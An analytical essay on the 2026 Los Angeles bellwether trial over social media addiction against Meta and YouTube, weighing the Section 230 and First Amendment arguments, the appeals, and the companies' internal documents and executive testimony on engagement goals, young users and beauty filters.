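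The example shows that content is necessary for the harm. Kuhl had already accepted that, and the cases she followed hold that it does not decide the matter. A missing handrail is still a cause of a fall, even if the person climbed the stairs only to reach something at the top. K.G.M. had to prove that infinite scroll harmed her when the feed held the kind of content Instagram feeds normally hold, not that it would harm a person watching paint dry.

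Casey Newton reverses Masnick's thought experiment in Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*. Newton imagines an Instagram that keeps its worst posts, including those about eating disorders and self-harm, but makes the user tap a button to see each one, sends no push notifications and does not autoplay videos. It seems obvious to Newton that this version would harm fewer people. This is a guess, but the comparison is the right one for a negligence case because it holds the posts constant and changes only what the company controls. Masnick's version keeps the features and changes the posts. Together, the two examples suggest that serious harm needs both the posts and the features, which is close to what Kuhl held.

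Masnick has a better argument about proof. If a girl develops body dysmorphia after years on Instagram, he asks, which post caused it, and in which scrolling session? He doubts that any jury could separate the effect of the design from the effect of the content she saw, let alone from the other troubles in her life. Kuhl instructed jurors to separate design from content but could not give them a method.

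He also worries that small sites will be sued over design choices, such as a chronic illness forum emailing members when somebody replies to them, or a local news site putting the newest comments first. Most such claims ought to fail, since a plaintiff would still have to prove carelessness and harm. But Section 230 has been valuable to small sites largely because it ends weak suits early, before the cost of gathering evidence and holding a trial. K.G.M.'s trial lasted six weeks, which Meta can afford but the forum probably could not, even if it won. Kuhl's approach does not adequately address this problem, because she left the jury to decide what caused the harm.

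### Is arranging posts a form of speech?

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, objects to separating design from content. In *Comments on the Jury Verdict in the Los Angeles Social Media Addiction Bellwether Trial*, he argues that social media services consist of third-party content and that their setup reflects "publishers' editorial decisions about how to present it". A newspaper editor makes such decisions when choosing which stories go on the front page. If a platform does the same when it orders and displays posts, Section 230 protects the arrangement as well as the posts, and the line between design and publishing is "illusory".

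YouTube made a similar argument under the First Amendment after the verdict. Its lawyers wrote that by attacking "likes, notifications, and curated feeds", K.G.M. had "directly targeted speech", according to MyNewsLA's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026). They meant both YouTube's own expression and what it enabled users to say. A like communicates approval of a video, and a notification may alert a user that a friend has posted one.

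Erwin Chemerinsky, a constitutional scholar whom Calvert quotes, adds that all media try to keep people coming back. Novels and television series use cliffhangers for this reason. But a cliffhanger is part of the story, while autoplay starts the next episode regardless of the story. Kuhl's reasoning could still apply to streaming services, which also use autoplay, because nothing in her distinction between design and content would exempt them.

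Newton replies to Goldman that some design decisions do not change the content. YouTube's videos are the same with or without autoplay, and TikTok would still be TikTok if it sent teenagers no notifications after midnight. Newton concedes that other changes affect both design and content, as would happen if Instagram recommended only educational posts. Pixel Envy's *A Different Perspective on the 'Design Choices' Social Media Company Verdicts* treats that overlap as less of a problem. It notes that platforms could show posts in order of date, or only from accounts a person follows, but many have chosen to fill their main feeds with material users never asked for. That is a fair reason to hold them responsible for the choice, but it does not show that the choice falls outside publishing, since editors also print things readers did not request.

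The answer therefore varies by feature. K.G.M.'s case is strongest on autoplay, the timing of notifications and beauty filters. Meta could remove a filter without changing anyone else's post, which makes filters the feature in her case most like Snapchat's Speed Filter. But even filters are complicated, because some came from outside developers and the altered faces K.G.M. saw in other people's photos were third-party content.

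The companies' strongest defense concerns their recommendations. Under *Wozniak*, Section 230 protects recommendations in California, and choosing which post to show next looks more like editing than anything else the apps do. But as Ratcliff explains, a federal appeals court held in a case about TikTok that algorithmic recommendations are the platform's own "first-party speech", which could let plaintiffs avoid Section 230. That would help them only to a limited extent, because a company can claim First Amendment protection for its own speech.

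Likes also pose a legal problem for K.G.M. Before trial, Kuhl set aside a 2025 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which held that a California law against showing like counts regulated the content of a platform's speech. Because Lanier attacked the like button anyway, YouTube can now argue that the trial went further than the ruling that allowed it.

### The post-trial ruling and the appeals

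Meta and YouTube raised both defences again when they asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict. At the hearing on 4 June 2026, Meta argued that K.G.M. was addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms themselves (Varona, 2026, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). By this it meant the messages, likes and photos other people sent or posted. Meta argued that the features merely helped to publish them.

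Kuhl rejected this five days later in a 26-page ruling. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had caused K.G.M.'s harms, including addiction, "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. She reached the same conclusion about YouTube, saying the harms "flowed directly from that design architecture". According to Insurance Journal, she also said that Section 230 does not address design choices and that jurors had been told repeatedly not to consider content.

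The emphasis on addiction helps K.G.M. because an inability to stop scrolling depends less on any particular post than the other harms do. Her distress about her body is harder to separate from the faces she was looking at, except where it came from filters on her own photos.

*YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026) reports that Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July. YouTube followed less than a week later, and AP reported that the companies' lawyers would set out their arguments in later filings. The companies' statements suggest that they will repeat earlier arguments. A Meta spokesperson said that the plaintiffs' theory "attempts to improperly circumvent Section 230 and the First Amendment". The appeals judges will have more freedom than Kuhl, who had to follow *Wozniak*, because they can reconsider how far its reasoning extends.

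Meta has lost on related points in other courts. In Massachusetts, where the state is suing over Instagram, Meta argued that it uses "so-called 'design features'" to decide how to organise and display posts, and that this is publishing. Legal Newsline reported that Meta also claimed immunity from being sued at all, not just from liability. The state's highest court ruled in April 2026 that Section 230 did not bar the claims. In August the Ninth Circuit rejected immunity from suit in the federal social media cases. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports the court's view that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not prevent a lawsuit. That decision concerned whether Meta could appeal before trial and left open whether infinite scroll counts as publishing.

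The First Amendment argument is also before the federal courts. Meta (2025) used *Moody* to challenge a California law restricting personalised feeds for teenagers, arguing that such feeds are the same kind of edited compilation that the Supreme Court had protected. In August, Davila (2026) denied preliminary injunctions in a group of federal suits about algorithmic feeds (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). Those denials are not final decisions, and neither the federal rulings nor the Massachusetts one binds the California court that will hear K.G.M.'s case.

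That court could also agree with the companies about only some features, deciding, for example, that the First Amendment protects likes but not autoplay. Because the jurors judged each platform as a whole, the verdict forms would not show whether they had relied on likes.

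## Meta's internal documents and the testimony of its executives

K.G.M.'s lawyers took much of their evidence about how Meta designed and ran Instagram from the company's own files. Mark Lanier questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, on 11 February 2026 and Mark Zuckerberg a week later. K.G.M.'s side called both men as adverse witnesses, so it could question them as opponents. Brian Boland, a former Meta vice president, testified on 19 February, and Arturo Béjar, another former employee, testified on 5 March.

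*Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Lanier drew on thousands of pages of emails, slides and chats. His team compared Meta with the tobacco companies. *Meta faces tough test as Calif. social media addiction trial reaches midpoint* (Dinzeo, 2026) notes that the tobacco trials were largely about what those companies knew about smoking and whether they hid or disregarded that knowledge.

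Company documents are good evidence of what a company knew and what it prioritized. An email warning that a filter may harm teenage girls shows that somebody at Meta saw a risk, and the reply may show how much the recipient cared. Neither can show that the filter harmed K.G.M. The documents were therefore mainly relevant to whether Meta was careless and whether it should have warned users. Proof that Meta caused K.G.M. harm had to come from experts, studies and her own history.

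Before the trial, Meta complained in *Beyond the Headlines* (January 2026) that plaintiffs' lawyers had "selectively cited" its internal documents to build a misleading story. During the trial, a company spokesperson said that the jury's only task was to decide whether K.G.M.'s struggles would have existed without Instagram, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Pivot in Addiction Trial to Accuser's History*. But the jurors also had to decide whether Meta had been careless, so the documents mattered more than the spokesperson's account implied. Instagram could also have made existing struggles worse.

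### Targets for time spent

Zuckerberg told Congress in 2024 that he did not give Instagram's team goals for increasing the time people spent on the app. Reuters' *Zuckerberg Testifies in Youth Screen Addiction Trial* (2026) reports that Lanier challenged this with emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg sought double-digit increases in time spent. A 2015 email set the goal for 2016 at 12%, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). K.G.M. was 10 for more than half of 2016, and Lanier pressed Zuckerberg on what Meta wanted from users when she was that age.

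Zuckerberg replied that the company used to have goals for time spent on its apps, but that he had later told teams to focus on "utility and value instead". He said he assumed people would use an app more if it was valuable to them, but that this was different from telling employees to make people spend more time on it. In testimony for a separate trial in New Mexico, he said the time goals ended in 2017, according to *'That's not what we're trying to do'* (Lee, 2026).

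Most of the documents roughly fit that account. Luciano-Adams reported that most of those focused on time spent came from 2017 or 2018. Two later documents are harder to reconcile with it. In a 2022 performance review, Mosseri described his main goal as keeping Instagram culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens". Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that Lanier also showed jurors "milestones" in which average daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026.

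Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people found Instagram valuable, and said it was one of the few ways to compare the app with its competitors. His answer is fairly convincing for the milestones, because a company can expect use to grow without instructing anyone to make it grow, and six more minutes over three years is about 5% a year, well below the 12% he had wanted for 2016. It is less convincing for Mosseri's review, because an executive who measures his own success by time spent has a reason to increase it even if his team has no formal target.

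These two documents have little to do with what happened to K.G.M. She was about 16 in 2022, and the milestones start in the year she sued. The documents mattered more to whether jurors believed Zuckerberg when he said Meta had changed.

Lanier then asked Zuckerberg whether people also tend to use something more if it is addictive. Zuckerberg answered that this could be true but that he didn't think it applied here. Time spent can't show whether he was right, because a girl who spends three hours happily talking with her friends adds as much to Meta's total as one who spends three hours wishing she could put the phone down. To tell them apart, Meta would have to ask them how they felt about that time.

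Lanier also showed the jury an insider's description of the algorithm as "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement in a maximally principle-less way". Zuckerberg disputed that the algorithm was designed simply to maximise engagement. If accurate, the description supports the claim that Meta ranked posts by expected engagement. It does not show that Meta wanted the rewards to be unpredictable, which Lanier's slot machine comparison implied.

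Eric Goldman, the law professor who rejects the distinction between design and content, thought the evidence proved something nobody disputed, that Meta sought more engagement. He said in *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles* (Bansal, 2026) that the plaintiffs also had to show that Meta had "intentionally" addicted its users. That test is too strict for K.G.M.'s negligence claim, which required her to show only that Meta had failed to take reasonable care.

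### Why Meta wanted young users

Several documents suggest that young users were commercially important to Meta because they tended to stay. An employee's email about the company's plans for 2017 opened by saying that Zuckerberg had made teenagers the top priority for the year. A 2018 presentation titled "M&A and market landscape review" concerned retention, meaning how many people keep using an app after joining. Its author wrote that Meta had "definitively established tweens as the highest retention age group in the United States". People who joined Facebook at 11 had about four times the long-term retention of those who joined at 20. Dinzeo and Luciano-Adams date the presentation to 2018, while Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) dates the retention figure to 2020.

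John Chandler, a marketing expert who testified for K.G.M., told the jury about a paper in which another employee estimated what Meta would lose by not having teens on Facebook. The employee put the loss at $150 million in 2019, rising to $1.8 billion by 2030, with a total present value of $12 billion. The employee also estimated that Facebook would have 30 million fewer users by 2030.

Dividing $12 billion by 30 million gives $400 for each missing user. This crude calculation helps explain why the author thought Meta should be willing to spend $100 to $200 to recruit a teenager.

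Zuckerberg testified that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue. Meta has also argued that minors see fewer ads and have less money to spend than adults. Chandler cited outside research estimating that Instagram earned nearly $5 billion in one year from ads seen by users under 17. The two figures are incompatible, because $5 billion would be less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue only if the total exceeded $500 billion, far more than the company takes in. Chandler called the estimate the "gold standard", but Meta pointed out that none of the study's five authors had experience in modelling ad revenue.

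The 1% figure doesn't really rebut the argument about retention, because teenagers who bring in little revenue today can bring in a great deal over 20 years. The employee had already noted that older users bring in much more revenue per person and that younger ones stay longer.

Even so, these documents prove less than their tone suggests. The retention and lifetime value figures are about Facebook, not Instagram. Most companies also want customers who stay for decades, as banks do when they offer accounts to children. A plan to recruit young people is evidence of carelessness only when combined with evidence that Meta knew the app could hurt them.

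Some of the best-known lines about young users come from outside the Los Angeles trial. California's opening at a later trial in Oakland included a study titled "Long Term Retention: The Young Ones Are The Best Ones", according to The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'*. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, cites an estimate that a 13-year-old was worth about $270 to Meta over a lifetime, and slides on recruiting users through schools. There is no sign that K.G.M.'s jury saw the estimate or the slides.

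### Children under 13

Zuckerberg had told Congress that Instagram did not allow children under 13. Lanier confronted him with an internal estimate that more than 4 million children under 13 were using it in 2015. NPR reported that this was about 30% of American children aged 10 to 12 (Allyn, 2026). K.G.M. was probably one of them if she joined at 9.

The estimate shows that Meta knew its age rule was failing, and other documents suggest that some employees saw these children as an opportunity. Lanier showed Zuckerberg a goal of increasing the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram. Zuckerberg said he did not remember the context of an email "from more than ten years ago". Slides attached to the 2017 email on teenagers listed "under 13s" as a "big bet" for the year. One slide included a goal of increasing monthly users, daily users and time spent in this age group.

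In a staff chat, one employee wrote, "Oh good, we're going after under-13-year-olds now?" A colleague replied that Zuckerberg had been talking about it for a while, and another described his last mention of it as "gross". According to the 2018 presentation, if Meta wanted to "win big with teens", it had to "bring them in as tweens".

Zuckerberg said that Lanier was taking his words out of context and misrepresenting some of the memos. He said the 2018 presentation might have been referring to services built for children under 13. Meta's lawyers likewise suggested that the references to under-13s were about possible products for children that the company later abandoned.

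That is a plausible reading of the "big bet" and of the line about tweens. It does not explain the goal for 10-year-olds, if the goal was for Instagram itself, as Michigan Public reported. It also fits poorly with the retention figures, which describe people who had joined Facebook at 11. "I thought y'all didn't have any of those?" Lanier asked. The figures show that by 2018 Meta had studied how valuable such users were, but they do not prove that it knowingly let them in, since it may have worked out their real ages only later.

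Zuckerberg conceded that "a meaningful number" of children lie about their age to join. He said that Meta had developed better ways of finding and removing them, and that he regretted not doing so sooner. Lanier replied that those measures did not exist when K.G.M. joined.

Under Kuhl's earlier rulings, jurors could not hold Meta liable for weak age checks, but the evidence about under-13s was still relevant to whether Meta could have foreseen that a child would use Instagram. Meta's files contained an estimate of 4 million under-13s, so it would have been hard for Meta to argue that a child of K.G.M.'s age was an unexpected user.

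### Research on compulsive use and wellbeing

In a podcast interview in March 2020, Mosseri agreed that people could become addicted to social media. He told the jury that he had not been careful with his words, according to Rolling Stone India's *Instagram Head Adam Mosseri Testifies, Says 'Problematic Use' Is Not 'Clinical Addiction'* (2026). He distinguished clinical addiction from "problematic use", which he defined as someone spending more time on Instagram "than they feel good about". He conceded that this "definitely happens", Newsday reported. He also described 16 hours a day on the app as problematic use, according to Newser's *Instagram Boss* (2026). Lanier had said in his opening statement that K.G.M.'s highest recorded use of Instagram in one day was 16 hours.

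Experts testified about whether such use is an addiction. Neither negligence nor failure to warn requires a diagnosis, so for the question of what Meta knew, Mosseri's concession matters more than whether the use is called an addiction. But he conceded little, because his definition is very broad. He said it would also cover watching television too late at night, and few companies would think they had to warn people about that.

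Lanier also asked Mosseri about Project MYST (Meta Youth and Social Emotional Trends), a study that Meta carried out with the University of Chicago. The fullest account, Tech Oversight Project's *Adam Mosseri Haunted by Past Social Media Addiction Comments, Meta Document Deletion* (2026), is openly hostile to Meta but quotes from the court transcript. Lanier read out a finding that "parental and household factors" had little association with how attentive teenagers said they were to their social media use. Parental supervision had no association with attentiveness, whether parents or teenagers reported the supervision. Teenagers with more adverse experiences, such as being bullied at school or being close to a problem drinker, reported less attentiveness.

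Meta never published the study. Mosseri had approved it but testified that he remembered only its title, saying, "We do lots of research projects."

The quoted findings are too weak to support the Tech Oversight Project's conclusion that parental supervision makes no measurable difference to whether teenagers use social media compulsively. They concern attentiveness, which is not the same as compulsive use, and they show only associations. If parents supervise most closely the children who already struggle to put their phones down, supervision could help those children, yet a survey might still find them no more attentive than children whose parents never needed to intervene.

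The findings are still a problem for Meta, because it has long pointed to parents as part of the solution. Meta maintains that teenagers' experience of social media can depend on how they use it, what protections are in place and how involved their parents are. Its own study found no link between parental supervision and attentive use, so Meta had reason to check whether its parental controls worked.

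The result on adverse experiences could help either side. Meta argued that K.G.M.'s turbulent home life caused her troubles. But if Meta had evidence that children from such homes found it harder to manage their social media use, it had more reason to protect them. Her home life could have both harmed her and made her more vulnerable to Instagram.

Meta surveyed about 269,000 users on their bad experiences on Instagram, in a project known internally as BEEF. Lanier introduced a message thread in which one researcher told another about an instruction to delete the answers about emotional impact, for "policy/legal reasons", and said that surveys could no longer ask about emotions. Mosseri said that he did not know the researcher, that the researcher was "mistaken", and that Meta still had BEEF data. He also admitted that he had never read the whole survey.

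His answer does not settle the point, because Meta could have deleted the responses to one question and kept the rest. The messages do not show what the responses were or who gave the instruction. If the researcher was right, Meta chose to know less about how its app affected people. That would not have protected it against the warning claim, which also covered dangers a reasonable company should have known about.

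Other documents discussed harm more directly. Lanier confronted Zuckerberg with a "youth empathy" document that referred to "known negative effects" of more screen time, including disrupted sleep and long-term cognitive effects. In other research, Meta's staff acknowledged that some adolescents were more likely to develop mental health problems from unhealthy social media use. They listed poor self-esteem, negative body image, negative social comparison and exposure to online bullying. Dinzeo noted that K.G.M. had suffered all four, though jurors could not hold Meta liable for the bullying.

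Zuckerberg maintained that existing science has not shown that social media worsens mental health. That can be true even if Meta's staff were worried, because a company can have good reason to suspect a danger long before scientists prove it. His answer was reasonable on general causation but weaker on whether Meta should have warned parents about lost sleep.

The Tech Oversight Project also reports that Lanier confronted Mosseri with a chat in which one employee wrote "IG is a drug" and another, whose reply began with "Lol", wrote "We're basically pushers." The chat shows how employees talked, but a joke between colleagues is poor evidence of how Instagram affects the brain.

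Lanier made a similar point with a blog post that Instagram published under Mosseri's name in December 2021, the day before he testified to the Senate. A footnote cited a paper about making social media "less addictive" with digital nudges, which are small prompts that steer people's choices. Mosseri said the post cited the paper because of the nudges. That is a fair reply, since a writer can use one idea from a paper without accepting the rest. But after that post, Meta could not easily say it was unaware of researchers' concerns about addiction.

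### The argument over cosmetic-surgery filters

The emails on beauty filters are the clearest record of Meta's executives weighing a risk to teenagers against growth. After outside developers published filters that imitated cosmetic surgery, Meta temporarily banned filters that changed a face in ways makeup could not, and its executives then argued over whether to make the ban permanent. *Instagram chief defends youth protections in California addictive-design trial* (Swift, 2026) reported that this debate featured prominently in Mosseri's testimony of more than five hours.

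The positions below come from the accounts by Rolling Stone India and the Tech Oversight Project.

| Executive | Role | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Margaret Gould Stewart | Vice president of product design | Keep the ban, because outside experts were "nearly unanimous on the harm" |
| Nick Clegg | Head of global affairs | Reversing the ban would be "a very unwise thing to do" |
| John Hegeman | Senior executive | A blanket ban would make Meta less competitive in Asia, including India |
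| Andrew Bosworth | Senior executive, later chief technology officer | The research was "compelling", but a strict ban might send users to less careful apps |
| Adam Mosseri | Head of Instagram | Lift the ban but stop recommending the filters |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive | Lift the ban but stop recommending the filters |

A memo gave Mosseri and Zuckerberg two options. Continuing the ban on the filters would reduce concerns about wellbeing but had one drawback, "Limits growth". Lifting the ban and removing the filters from recommendations would affect growth less but leave a "notable well-being risk". They chose to lift the ban.

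Reports differ on what Meta then did. The Tech Oversight Project describes a full reversal. According to Rolling Stone India, Meta brought back most filters but kept its ban on those that promoted plastic surgery. Luciano-Adams similarly reports that users could make and use filters that went beyond makeup, but that Meta did not recommend them and banned those that mimicked or promoted surgery. This account probably explains the conflict, because Mosseri had backed the looser option by email, but the final policy kept part of the ban.

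Mosseri defended the final policy and said he might have misread an earlier email when he backed the looser option. He said Meta had tried to allow only effects that makeup could achieve but "had trouble defining that line". When Lanier accused him of putting profit before young users, he replied that he had never worried about the effect on the share price. His reply does not fully address the memo, which listed lost growth as the downside of the ban.

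Zuckerberg told jurors that he had seen too little evidence that the filters were harmful and had a "high bar" for restricting what people could express. He added that Meta had never made its own filters that mimicked cosmetic surgery. Lanier countered that Meta had consulted 18 outside experts and that all of them raised concerns, according to Education Week's *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids' Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026). Luciano-Adams also mentions a University of Chicago study, commissioned by Facebook, suggesting that beauty filters harmed teenage girls' mental health. That study appears to be separate from Project MYST.

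In an email to Zuckerberg in April 2020, Stewart wrote that there would be no hard data on causal harm "for many years, if ever". She asked for a "moderately protective stance" anyway because of the risk to minors, and mentioned that one of her teenage daughters had been hospitalized twice, partly for body dysmorphia. She acknowledged that this made her somewhat biased.

So Stewart and Zuckerberg agreed that the evidence was incomplete but disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Under negligence law, a company may have to act before harm is proven if a reasonable company would do so, given how likely and serious the harm is and the burden of preventing it. The ban was already in force, so keeping it would have taken little technical work, though it would have meant some lost growth and some limits on users' expression. This seems to be K.G.M.'s best documentary evidence that Meta had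 been careless.

Meta could reply that the same emails show it took care. Its staff raised a concern, it consulted experts, its executives debated the issue, and the final policy restricted the worst filters. If Meta had consulted no one, Lanier would have had fewer embarrassing emails to use against it. This is a serious defence, but it is weaker if the experts really were nearly unanimous, because Meta then rejected much of the advice it asked for.

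K.G.M. was diagnosed with body dysmorphia by about spring 2020, when Meta decided to lift the ban, so lifting it could not have started her condition. The emails are therefore better evidence of how Meta made decisions than of what made her ill.

### What former employees told the jury

Boland testified the day after Zuckerberg. He had spent 11 years at the company, much of it building the advertising business, and said its leaders consistently put growth and advertising revenue ahead of safety. He told jurors that keeping people safe "was not important to Mark or the company", according to Daily Journal's *Former Meta vice president says growth trumped user safety* (2026). He said this contributed to his decision to leave. *In US social media trial, Meta's internal records complicate its youth narrative* (Dinzeo, 2026) also quotes him as calling Meta a "black box", meaning that outsiders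 cannot see what happens inside it.

Boland could help jurors interpret the documents because he had seen how the business worked. But his claim about what mattered to Zuckerberg is an opinion about another person's motives, and he had worked mainly in advertising, not in research on teenagers.

Béjar had more relevant experience, since he had overseen safety as a director at Meta. He told the jury that the company's leaders knew of "staggering" rates of harm to children and chose to bury the problem, according to *Meta Knew About Addiction Issues and Misled Parents, Whistleblowers Testify in Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). His testimony supports K.G.M.'s claim that Meta had information parents lacked. Still, a high overall rate of harm would not show how much of the harm came from features such as autoplay and how much from posts and messages, for which the jury could not hold Meta liable.

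### Safety tools as a defence

Meta's executives said the company had made Instagram safer over time. Mosseri pointed to controls that let parents set a "hard" limit on daily use and block the app at certain hours. Meta also now gives minors restricted accounts, called Teen Accounts. Zuckerberg testified that the company's old motto, "move fast and break things", was about software development and had never applied to users' wellbeing.

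Kimberly Pallen, a trial lawyer at Withers who was not involved in the case, found this persuasive. She told Bansal it supported an argument that Meta had acted reasonably by improving its systems and revisiting old policies as concerns emerged. Mosseri said at the end of his testimony that Instagram keeps changing, so it will always be possible to look back a couple of years and find features it did not yet have.

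He is right that a missing feature does not by itself prove carelessness. But jurors had to consider what was reasonable during K.G.M.'s childhood, and most of the tools came late for her. When Instagram announced its "Take a Break" reminders in December 2021, she was 15 or 16 and had used the app for at least four years. A reminder to stop scrolling did not require any recent invention, so the pace of technology did not justify Meta's delay.

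The tools also have to work. At the later Oakland trial, Mosseri testified about how few people used a take-a-break feature (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*). K.G.M.'s jury did not hear that testimony, but it did hear the Project MYST findings on parental supervision. An optional tool is likely to help least when children cannot stop scrolling and their parents do not supervise them.

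In August 2026, five months after the Los Angeles verdict, Meta reached a proposed settlement with 52 attorneys general who had accused it of misleading the public about features that may harm young people. Psychiatric Times (2026) reported that, if the court approved, Meta would pay up to $18 billion over ten years and add protections, including stronger parental controls.

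## YouTube's internal documents and its case that it is not social media

In an internal document from February 2016 that was presented at the trial, the team behind YouTube's main app wrote that it aspired to make the app "Addictive". YouTube's lawyers told the jury that the service was neither addictive nor social media.

Rachel Lanier's *Written Testimony* (2026) to a US Senate subcommittee gives the fullest list of these documents. Lanier, who tried the case with her father, Mark Lanier, wrote that the exhibits had gone into evidence at trial. She represented one side and selected them to persuade Congress to change the law, but her testimony includes their dates and wording.

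| Date | Document | Content | K.G.M.'s age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June 2012 | Email with notes from an "iOS Creator App Review" | The goal is "not viewership, it's viewer addiction" | 6 |
| 18 March 2013 | Slides for a staff meeting | A goal of 1 billion hours of viewing a day by 2016 | About 7 |
| 2015 | Slides by Tristan Harris, Google's design ethicist | Unpredictable rewards work like slot machines | About 9 |
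| 4 February 2016 | Presentation by the main app team | The app should be "Addictive" | 9 or 10 |
| 21 August 2019 | Planning slide for YouTube Kids, the children's version | Main YouTube is "Focused on Tweens and Beyond" | 13 or 14 |

### A billion hours a day

When YouTube's staff saw the 2013 slides, people were watching about 175 million hours of video a day. The new target, described in the slides as a "Big Hairy Audacious Goal", required viewing to increase almost sixfold, with growth of 45% to 56% every year.

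A YouTube slide headed "Big Rocks" set out plans to increase daily users and watch time per visit. Rachel Lanier says it listed autoplay, queueing and resuming a video as ways to do this. YouTube did not launch autoplay on desktop computers until 2015, so the slide suggests that the company saw autoplay as a way to lengthen viewing well before then.

YouTube was pursuing the goal in 2014, the year K.G.M. used the service most, so its timing is more relevant to her childhood than that of Mosseri's 2022 performance review at Instagram.

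On 23 February 2026, Mark Lanier questioned Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice president of engineering, about the goal. "YouTube is not designed to maximize time," Goodrow replied, according to Channels Television's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026). He said the aim was to give people "the most value". Zuckerberg had given a similar answer about Instagram, but it was harder for Goodrow to give because YouTube had set its headline target in hours.

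Watch time is probably a better sign of satisfaction than the number of videos started, because a misleading title can get someone to click but will not keep them watching for 20 minutes. But, as with Meta's figures, the total does not show how many of those hours viewers regretted. Lanier also told jurors that Goodrow's pay rose with the company's share price. That gave him a financial interest in growth, as it would almost any senior employee paid partly in shares.

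### "Viewer addiction" and slot machines

The 2012 email is the most quotable of the documents but one of the weakest as evidence. An unnamed employee wrote the line in what seems to be a collection of thoughts about a new app, which the email's title suggests was for people who make videos. According to a report by The Independent carried by Newswav, John Harding, the vice president of engineering for YouTube Music and YouTube Premium, said in a 2025 deposition that he was unsure whether the email meant that YouTube intended to make the app addictive.

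The 2016 presentation is better evidence because it describes what a whole team wanted from YouTube's main app, including that it "should compel users to come back more and more often". The team may have wanted the app to be addictive only in the sense people in marketing often use, meaning that customers love it, but "compel" is an odd word for a service meant only to be useful. The quoted lines show that the team wanted to bring people back often, but they do not mention children or harm, so they do not show a decision to accept injuries to young viewers.

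Harris's slides differ as evidence because he was criticising his own employer. In the slides, titled "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention", he discussed "intermittent variable rewards", where a person keeps checking because they only sometimes find a new like or comment. Harris wrote that such rewards are "the most addictive and the hardest to stop", and he called Google's products "attention casinos", according to Rachel Lanier.

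The slides show that somebody at Google understood the mechanism behind Mark Lanier's slot machine comparison and warned colleagues about it. A careful company would look into such a warning from its own ethicist. But Harris was writing about Google's products generally, and the slides do not show that YouTube's engineers chose to make rewards unpredictable. His examples also fit likes and comments much better than they fit a music video that a user has looked up.

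### Children as an audience

On the 2019 slide, YouTube Kids was "Focused on Younger Kids", aged 4 to 7, and also available to those aged 8 to 12. Main YouTube was focused on everyone aged 8 and over, and also available to those aged 4 to 7. Rachel Lanier points out that main YouTube is meant for people over 13, and she reads the slide's arrows as a pipeline from one service to the other.

Moving children to a new service as they grow up is not sinister in itself, but the slide includes 8-year-olds in the main service's intended audience, five years below YouTube's own minimum age. After that, YouTube could hardly claim that child viewers were unforeseeable. Still, K.G.M. was already a teenager in August 2019, so the slide is poor evidence of what YouTube planned when she began watching at 6.

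### Television or social network?

YouTube's lawyer Luis Li argued in his opening statement on 10 February that YouTube is a streaming service, that people come to it for particular videos, which features such as recommendations help them find, and that anyone who dislikes a feature can turn it off. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) describes the claim that YouTube is not social media as one of the company's core arguments at trial. Li sometimes put it more cautiously. Daily Journal's *Google tells jurors plaintiff not addicted to YouTube in bellwether trial* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I'm not sure YouTube is social media".

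The verdict form did not require jurors to decide whether YouTube was social media, and a streaming service can also be negligent. The label mattered because much of the case concerned *social media* addiction, and evidence about the pull of friends' approval on Instagram may have little bearing on somebody watching cookery videos. Li used this distinction against Dr. Bagot, who had called YouTube K.G.M.'s "gateway" to other apps. Luciano-Adams reported that Li told jurors the gateway theory was "based on social validation", which Bagot had once said YouTube did not require.

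YouTube lacks some features of a social network. Goodrow testified that it was not a place for friends to connect or to share vanishing messages. But it has likes, public comments, notifications, recommendations and, in Shorts, an endless feed of brief videos much like Instagram's Reels. Users also make most of its content. Netflix and Disney+, the services to which Li compared it, do not let children upload videos for strangers to react to.

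K.G.M. used YouTube that way, posting videos and liking them from her extra accounts, and she kept using the site when commenters bullied her. Li's comparison with Netflix does not describe the YouTube that K.G.M. used as a child, though it is reasonable for a viewer who only streams music.

Dr. Anna Lembke, a Stanford addiction specialist who testified for K.G.M., responded to the comparison with television. Courthouse News' *'It's not an addiction'* reports her explanation that a viewer's interaction with a television "doesn't change the programing", whereas YouTube responds to what each person does. Her distinction applies to broadcast television but not to Netflix, which also recommends programmes based on what people have watched.

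Li's point that people mostly watch YouTube on their televisions does little to show that it is not social media. In Fortune's *The exec behind YouTube Shorts* (2026), published five months after the verdict, the executive in charge of Shorts said that "decision fatigue" was leading people to watch short videos on living-room televisions. A feed can therefore keep the same design on a television, and people who are tired of deciding are not obviously looking for a particular video.

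Li also showed jurors a 2017 email saying that the company had "thoughtfully decided to forego viral videos" and wanted to focus on channels instead. This helps YouTube's case because it suggests that the company turned down an easy way to attract viewers. But YouTube later launched Shorts, so the email doesn't show how the service was designed throughout K.G.M.'s adolescence.

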